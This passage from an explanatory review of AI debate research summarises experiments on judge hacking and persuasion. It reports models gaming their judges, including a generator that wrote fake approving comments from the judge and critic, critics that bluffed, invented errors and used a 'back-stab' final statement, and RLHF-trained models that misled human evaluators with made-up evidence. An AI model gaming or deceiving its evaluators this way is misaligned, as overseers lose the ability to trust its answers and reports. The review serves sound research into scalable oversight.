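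| Hypothetical judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Generator's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hacking | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.11 |

The solutions are equally good in all three rows, but the generator's reward ranges from 0.08 to 0.96. Accuracy falls only eight points when the generator fools the judge, because most answers are correct, so a lenient judge is usually right. MCC falls by more than half, and it also falls when the judge becomes too strict. Kenton and colleagues therefore defined reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training.

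### The answers improved and the judge held up

Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then dropped. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
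|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| AI judge with critic (debate) | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and verified answers (2.1 points out of 4.7). The absolute gain is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the figure overconfident. They also pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and compared them with three RLAIF runs and a single run on verified answers.

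Debate's stability after the peak matters more. The researchers could find the RLAIF model's peak only because they had the answers. A developer training a model on questions without known answers would see only a rising reward, and would probably train past the peak. The table therefore makes RLAIF look better than it would probably be in practice.

Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying during training. To check, Kenton and colleagues had versions of the generator debate critics from slightly earlier or later in training. The generator seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic even earlier, and they saw no clear cycles. They compared only versions close to each other in training, so the test could have missed slower cycles.

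### What the model learned without an opponent

In one of the problems, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters.

Late in RLAIF training, the model answered 128 to a problem about the orders in which a secretary could type letters from a pile after lunch. That is the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile, and it assumes that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might bring it later in the afternoon, and counting these cases gives the correct answer, 704. After its solution, the model wrote approving comments as if from the judge and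 from "Bob", the critic, including "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic took part. The real judge repeated the model's reasoning and approved the answer.

The model impersonated the judge or critic in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through RLAIF training, and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a companion post, Kenton and colleagues report that a single model learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

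With a critic in training, the generator did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. This supports the main reply to the pessimists, that an opponent makes tricks less effective. Giving the judge two solutions to compare did not have this effect. When the researchers rewarded the solution the judge preferred, the model hacked the judge even faster than with one solution, because the judge based its preference on things other than correctness. Seeing two consultants had helped Arnesen and colleagues' judge, but those consultants always defended different answers and quoted evidence that the judge lacked.

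### The critic learned to bluff

The critic's arguments did not become honest. It often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but rarely did so late in training. Some of its objections pointed to steps that the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles won occasional votes but seldom a majority.

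In one debate, the generator correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the generator had made a decisive error by contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra, found that the generator had handled this case correctly, and rejected the objection. In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the generator had calculated a minimum at a point the variables could never reach, and the judge ruled against the generator.

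The researchers tried two sets of instructions. One told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and criticising only errors that mattered. The other asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. This was to be expected, because a critic facing a correct answer can earn a vote only by misleading the judge, and about three quarters of the answers are correct by the time accuracy peaks.

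Kenton and colleagues write that the critic may lie and the protocol would still be working correctly, since developers would keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They thus defend debate as a way to train good answers, but give up the hope in the 2018 proposal that both debaters would end up telling the truth. They are also uneasy about how the critic argued in practice. It used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against "catastrophic" flaws, behaviour they call judge hacking.

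### Word limits

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution first and attacking whatever looked weakest, while the generator had to prepare for any possible attack.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Runs with different limits reached similar peak accuracy, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

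A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the judge may approve a solution that a longer critique would have exposed. Such a limit also removes only one weakness, the judge's preference for longer arguments, which Khan and colleagues had blocked the same way. Kenton and colleagues want less restrictive ways to balance the game.

### Better answers alongside a hacked judge

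In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder levels of MATH, a standard dataset of competition mathematics. The experiment had no tight word limits. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the original Qwen model.

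The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training with the judge alone but worse than training on verified answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, because that judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

But the weak judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of the longer debates, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. The researchers found in the transcripts that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the longer debates it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked right, then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and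 colleagues call this the "back-stab" strategy.

The proposer could keep improving because its training compared attempts at the same problem. The researchers ran eight debates per problem and compared each proposal's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the judge at first approves 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but only 10% and 2% after the critic learns to bluff. Correct solutions still get a higher average reward, so training still favours them, although the smaller difference makes learning slower and noisier. If the judge rejected everything, there would be no difference and the proposer would learn nothing. This may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits but kept rising here, where the judge still approved some solutions.

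Wells and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gain in accuracy. The results come from a single random seed, they put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge-only baseline, and they did not test a critic that stays unchanged. They think the judge hacking may be the more important finding, and they attribute it to rules that always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. It might help to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, or to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would produce a robust game or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

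### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

The two experiments are very similar, but one reports that debate reduces reward hacking and the other reports that hacking gets worse during debate training. The table shows the main differences.

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the original Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
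| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | The model initially failed more than a third |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No reported word limit |
| Visible critique | Up to 768 tokens per turn | 50 to 150 words |
| Answers | Improved | Improved, then stayed near the peak |
| Judge under debate | Rejected more and more correct answers | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

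Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. They think the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. Training is more likely to teach a critic rhetoric if the critic has little left to learn about finding real errors. Kenton and colleagues used a harder dataset, which left both roles room to improve, and updated all of the model's parameters.

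The length of the critiques is probably a bigger factor, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure when they removed their own limits. In both experiments, a critic free to write at length learned to exploit the judge, so the results agree more than their headlines suggest. But no one has compared the two set-ups by changing one thing at a time, so the effects of model, judge, dataset and word limit can't yet be separated. Carro and colleagues, reviewing the same work, describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

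Training can also fail before a model learns any tricks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models with prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to counter obfuscated arguments. The models hardly changed during training, so the failure is weak evidence about the protocol.

### Weaker judges and deceptive instructions

To approximate a judge that can't solve the problems itself, Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then hacked the judge faster, both with and without a critic. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

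Adding a third turn, in which the generator rebutted the critic, helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's MCC was more stable than with two turns, and the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and two turns. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. In one of the three-turn debates with the weakened judge, the critic vaguely urged the judge to recheck a step in the generator's calculus. The generator replied that the step was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. But the arguments got worse, as the generator also began using capital letters and making accusations against the critic.

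The researchers also told the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. Early in training it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, since correct answers were easier to defend. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a model with normal instructions, with or without a critic.

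A critic instructed to deceive made up arithmetic errors throughout training, and the weakened judge believed them. The generator's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training had thus removed the dishonesty of the generator, whose answers developers would keep, but not the critic's. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model prompted to deceive can stop more easily than one that learned deception in earlier training. They haven't tested a model of the latter kind.

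### Teaching a critic to tell the truth

One remedy is to reward the critic for being right, which Kenton and colleagues tried using the correct answers and a fixed generator. When they rewarded the critic for its own verdict on each solution, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore recognise errors but had trouble conveying what it knew to the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges readily adopted the opinion of a better-informed critic, so the difficulty may be specific to this judge.

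This result is awkward for debate, which depends on true arguments having an advantage. Bluffing was evidently easier to learn than persuading this judge of the truth. The experiment also used answer keys, which developers wouldn't have for the tasks where they most need debate.

Developers might avoid the problem by not training the critic at all, but the evidence on this conflicts. In its best-of-N experiments, Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic did about as well as one that grew stronger alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic gave no benefit over RLAIF, and concluded that the two roles must train together. The results may differ because training, unlike best-of-N selection, gives the proposer thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses.

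### Tricks spread more easily than skills

Kenton and colleagues also trained models on only a fifth of their problems. The model trained on verified answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model trained with the judge alone showed a smaller gap in its reward, so its ability to score well with the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes the same kinds of errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

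This makes step 3 of the pessimists' argument more plausible, since a trick that works on a few questions may spread to all the others during training. It also matters more for tasks such as judging the quality of writing or research, where there is no final answer to check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on these tasks, and they plan to train on them next.

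## Debates in which one side used manipulative or confident false arguments

The critics in the mathematics experiments learned to exaggerate and bluff, but other things changed too, so those experiments can't show how much the style alone moved the judge. Researchers can measure this more directly by adding such rhetoric to one side's speeches and comparing the verdicts. This tests whether presentation without new evidence changes verdicts, but not whether training would teach debaters to use such rhetoric.

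### Detective stories with planted rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University added rhetoric to debates for human judges. They used four short mysteries with known solutions, such as the theft of a diamond necklace at a cocktail party. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of a mystery website had suspected that person most. Each side retold the story, made its accusation, and then rebutted the other. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but not invent any. The judges read the debate without seeing the original story.

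In most of the debates, one side used one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the debater picks one fact, such as a hole in an alibi, and weighs everything said later against it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on one of seven common fallacies. In a false dilemma, for example, either the witness described the scene perfectly or she invented the whole encounter.
- **Jargon:** the debater puts ordinary facts into legal or forensic language, so that a witness's slip about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
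- **Length:** the debater adds another reason, with its own facts and explanation.

Length is therefore not a pure test of presentation, since the longer argument also contains more support for its conclusion.

For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four devices, two sides that could use them, and two versions of each), for 68 debates across all the stories. The culprit's accuser used the device in half of the manipulated debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. A judge who always sided with the debater using jargon would therefore be right in half of the jargon debates, the same accuracy as guessing. Counting how often the judge sides with the debater using the device would reveal this bias.

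Participants recruited online each judged a single debate, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict. The researchers analysed 369 verdicts after excluding people who had read implausibly fast or failed a simple question about the story. Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the device, and 49.7% of the time when the opponent had it. On average, verdicts shifted towards the side with the device by half of this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

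| Device | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |

No single device had a significant effect, even before the researchers corrected for running four tests. Only 72 to 76 people saw each device, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size. The estimated effects were all in the same direction and didn't differ significantly from one another (p = .956), so the experiment supports a general effect but doesn't identify which device causes it.

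The measured effect also differed between the two speakers, which the average does not show. In the plain debates, participants chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Giving that speaker a device did not raise the share, which was 66.9%, but giving one to the second speaker lowered it by about 21 points. The statistical model assumes that a device helps either side equally. The devices may have worked mainly for the speaker who was otherwise behind, though with only 72 verdicts on plain debates, the difference could be chance.

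### Accuracy and the order of the speakers

Going by the published totals, participants were right in about 51% of both the plain and the manipulated debates. The devices were bound to have little effect on average accuracy, because they helped each side equally often. Participants were right roughly 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser had the device and roughly 43% when the other side did. The devices thus helped true and false accusations about equally, so training with these judges would reward a debater for using them whichever answer it was defending.

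Judges in the plain debates were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, even though nobody was manipulating them. Judges who cannot assess the evidence well have little besides presentation to go on. The result may not carry over to debates that judges usually get right, such as those about stories hidden from the judge, with verified quotes.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they kept the same order in every version of a story, so the two orders were tested on different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. An order effect is still likely, because participants favoured the first speaker in the plain debates of both pairs, 75% of the time in one and 68% in the other.

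### Did the judges notice?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read a plain debate. Only 30% identified the side that used the device, and 11% identified the device itself.

People who identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But the question came after the verdict, so they may instead have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Either way, they were about as accurate as everyone else (52% against 51%), since rejecting a manipulative speaker helps only when that speaker is wrong.

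Experience did not protect people either. Those who said they knew the device in the text followed it as often as anyone else, and those most familiar with detective stories were right only 42% of the time. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

More promisingly, judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the necklace story, the culprit wore pointed heels that left dents in the carpet. Of the judges who cited physical evidence such as these dents, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 pointed to an innocent colonel whose large coat pockets could have hidden the necklace.

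Judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated speaker 69% of the time. The pattern varied by story, and in one about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges go through a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies before deciding, as researchers have proposed for courtrooms, but they did not test one.

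### Choices that affect the size of the shift

Before showing a manipulated debate to people, the researchers gave it to six AI models. They kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side, compared with its verdict on the plain version, and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and the average piece of jargon or bad reasoning would probably have less effect. But this selection resembles training, which also keeps what works on a judge, and the arguments selected for their effect on AI models also influenced people.

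A more serious limit is that the opponent could not respond to the devices. When the researchers gave one side a device, they rewrote only that side's accusation and rebuttal and kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate. Even the original rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opposing case, not its actual wording. The opponent could not point out a false dilemma or a technical term that added nothing. So the experiment did not test the main reply to the pessimists, which is that an opponent will expose such tricks. Liu and colleagues still write that presentation can sway people even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but their design doesn't support that claim.

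Other rules probably made the shift smaller. The debaters could not invent facts, whereas the trained critics in earlier experiments made up quotations and arithmetic errors. The researchers also fixed each side's evidence in advance, so a dishonest debater could not choose whatever was most misleading. However, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when every statement is accurate and the verdict is right, the framing of the evidence can still shape how a judge interprets it and decides later questions.

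### A confident falsehood against a plain fact

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested a simpler situation, in which neither side could reply to the other. For TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, they gave one copy of a model the correct answer to explain neutrally, and another copy a false answer to defend forcefully and emotionally, without ever admitting doubt. A judge from the same model family read the two answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

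One question was which Spanish football club with a black-and-white kit and a name beginning with "Real" helped to found the national league. The correct answer is Real Union. The speaker arguing for the wrong answer called it "the legendary club, Real Madrid!!"

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chose the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also wanted to count confident mistakes more heavily, so they defined a second measure:

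confidence-weighted override rate = (sum of confidence over wrong verdicts) / (sum of confidence over all verdicts).

Confidence was the judge's own rating, as a fraction of 5, multiplied by the probability the model assigned internally to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The table shows three hypothetical judges who each choose the false answer on 3 of 10 questions.

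| Hypothetical judge | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | Override rate | Confidence-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts its mistakes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 30% | 16% |
| Equally sure of everything | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| Surest of its mistakes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30% | 44% |

Agarwal and Khanna ran five small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and limited answers to between 30 and 300 words. They chart the weighted rates at which the falsehood won but don't give an overall figure. For most models, the rate was lowest when answers were about 90 to 120 words long. They suggest that very short answers contain too little to tell fact from confident falsehood, and that long ones leave more room for emotive language. Most models were also misled more often on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those designed to trick models. Phi-4, one of the largest of the five, stayed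 fairly confident even when it was wrong.

Agarwal and Khanna conclude that rhetorical style can override a factual answer. Their experiment can't establish this, because the false answer was always written persuasively and the true one neutrally, and they didn't test a case where both were neutral. A judge that chose Real Madrid may have been swayed by the exclamation marks, or it may already have believed the misconception. Even a judge choosing at random would have an override rate of 50%. The experiment shows that these models sometimes endorsed falsehoods with high confidence when nobody challenged them. In a real debate, the debater with the true answer could also argue forcefully and attack the false one.

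### Debaters that pick the judge's side

Debaters who choose their own answers can also please a judge by changing sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after learning that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

The researchers asked four models for their views on 300 questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model answered consistently. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge whose outlook conflicted with its view, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For instance, a model that put duty before revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

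The models often abandoned their own view for the one that suited the judge, but they rarely did so when they had no description of the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference). Expecting an opponent did not consistently discourage this pandering. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched views less often when they expected an opponent than when they expected to argue alone, but GPT-4o and o3 switched more often.

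These models pandered readily without any training to win debates, which bears on whether such training would make debaters pander. But the experiment doesn't show that pandering helps debaters win, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the persona described to the debaters.

The other main result, which seems to favor debate, is that all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this explanation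 from human psychology applies to AI.

The judge's own opinions may explain the contradiction better. When debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same verdict on a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models were arguing or which side each took. If the judge and the debaters tend to share moral views, a model defending its own belief is usually defending the judge's too, and can win with the weaker argument. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could not measure whether the judge was right.

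### Order and length

The simplest way to show that something other than evidence affects verdicts is to change only the order of two texts. When debaters spoke in turn in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Part of that advantage may come from better arguments, because the second speaker can answer the first in every round and has the last word. When an AI judge compares two finished texts, neither text responds to the other, so any difference caused by their order is bias.

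*BayesJudge* (2026) reports such a test on text summaries. The table covers the comparisons in which a judge's preference was inconsistent after the researchers swapped the two summaries.

| Judge | Inconsistent comparisons | Chose the second text both times | Chose the first text both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

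Position bias varies greatly by judge and task. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order of two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. This matters for debate because self-play is meant to produce evenly matched arguments.

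People may favour the first speaker. Human judges chose that side in 71% of the plain detective debates, while the six AI models used for screening chose it in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the same debates. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers can't assume an AI judge makes the same mistakes as the people it replaces.

The usual remedy for order bias is to have the judge read the debate in both orders and combine the verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the true side 60% of the time when it comes first and 90% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 75%. If a judge always picks the second text, the two readings produce a tie. Swapping removes the advantage of position but doesn't make the judge better at telling which side is right. In *LCES* (2025), a study of essay grading by comparison, correcting for order brought the grades of the inconsistent Mistral-7B closer to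 the reference scores, raising agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 on one dataset (1 is perfect). It made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini.

Swapping the order of speeches also requires that they make sense either way. When debaters take turns, the second speech answers the first, so reversing them would make the exchange incoherent. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write simultaneously in their 2026 experiment with human judges, then swapped the speeches within each round. Besides the order of the answers, AI judges are also sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists the grading criteria, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports.

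Swapping the order of the arguments doesn't remove a judge's bias toward longer ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. It recommends telling the judge to penalise padding or cutting answers to a fixed length. Debate researchers mostly use word limits, and critics trained without them learned to be verbose. But a strict limit can remove evidence, and Agarwal and Khanna's results suggest that judges may do worse with very short answers than with moderately long ones. Swapping and word limits don't correct for jargon, fallacies or a confident tone, which can appear in a short argument in either position.

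### Is debate worse than the alternatives?

The 8.6-point shift in verdicts shows that manipulation can sway debate judges, but not that it sways them more than people who supervise AI in other ways. Liu and colleagues had no participants who heard only one speaker or judged a case without a debate, so they can't tell whether the same techniques would shift verdicts more or less in those settings.

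A manipulative tactic can reduce accuracy more in debate than with a single speaker, even if debate remains more accurate. Suppose that adding jargon to the false side's arguments lowers people's accuracy from 75% to 66% in debates, and from 60% to 57% when they hear one speaker. The drop is three times as large in debate, but debate is still nine points more accurate. If the jargon instead lowered accuracy with one speaker from 60% to 40%, debate would be both more accurate and less affected by the jargon.

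The existing comparisons with consultancy mostly favour debate, but they don't include planted rhetoric. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that when humans acted as consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can bring that evidence back. The detective debates don't show whether an opponent can also neutralise a misleading style, because the opponents could not respond to it.

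Debate training would also tend to teach both sides the same manipulative techniques, since copies of one model learn from the same verdicts. The effects might cancel out, or two manipulative speeches might leave the judge with even less useful information. Liu and colleagues gave the technique to only one side at a time. To settle the comparison, researchers would need to put the same technique in a lone speaker's case, in one side of a debate, and in both sides, and let opponents read it before they reply.

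## Persuasion studies with no opposing speaker

The clearest support for the pessimists' mechanism comes from studies in which researchers reward a system for convincing someone, or tell it to, and nobody argues back. In two earlier studies, Khan and colleagues' judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, and Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool its judge when it had no critic. Both studies used AI judges, but other researchers have run similar tests on people.

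### Approval rose and correctness did not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead its evaluators when nobody intends it to. In most earlier work on AI that misleads, researchers told models to deceive or trained them on rewards designed to be exploited.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a small Llama model answered two-option questions from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers hired online then had three minutes with the story, the answer and the argument to decide which option was correct. In the second, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.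 Unlike a consultant, the models chose their own answers, so the set-up is closer to how developers use RLHF.

Asking people to judge answers at every training step would have cost too much, so the researchers used stand-ins for human approval. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model that imitated the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges, and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

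Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The models' answers were barely more correct after training, but the evaluators approved them more often.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts from Khan and colleagues' judges | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
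| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same problem. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. Models that the researchers trained on actual correctness gave better answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which points to the reward as the cause rather than reinforcement learning itself.

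Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize because they contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The trained model defended one wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open access, which convinced an evaluator. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators easily spotted its error.

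The programming result is the less surprising of the two, because the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, not for getting the hard cases right. Still, the reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63). The study's main limits are its small models and short deadlines. Evaluators had only three minutes for a story of 5,000 tokens, and the researchers didn't test whether more time or more skilled evaluators would have changed the outcome.

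By contrast, when Arnesen and colleagues trained a similar Llama model against an opponent on the same dataset, their judge became more accurate. The opponent can't explain all of the improvement, because the judge could also rely on verified quotes. Checking quotes in the same way would have exposed any that Wen and colleagues' model invented.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The largest persuasion experiments used prompts and selection instead of full training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each told to persuade the person of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

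Instructing the model to present facts and evidence worked best of eight persuasion strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in moral terms did worse than the bare instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than one point, so the tailored manipulation that many critics fear contributed little.

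The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to use facts.

| Model | Accurate claims, other strategies | Accurate claims, facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
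| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

These percentages don't show how many more claims the models made when told to use facts. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than ten with other strategies. At those rates, participants told to expect nothing different received more accurate claims (about 16, compared with at most eight) and many more inaccurate ones (about ten, compared with at most two).

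Best-of-N selection had a similar effect. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, and at each turn used the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When Khan and colleagues applied best-of-N to debaters, the debaters made up fewer quotes, but their judge, unlike the British participants, could see which quotes were fake.

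False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. A Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all the conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. On this evidence, a persuader gains from making more claims, and accuracy suffers as a side effect. That is a milder problem than a reward for lying, but rewarding persuasion still gives the model no reason to be accurate.

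### Better persuaders than champion debaters

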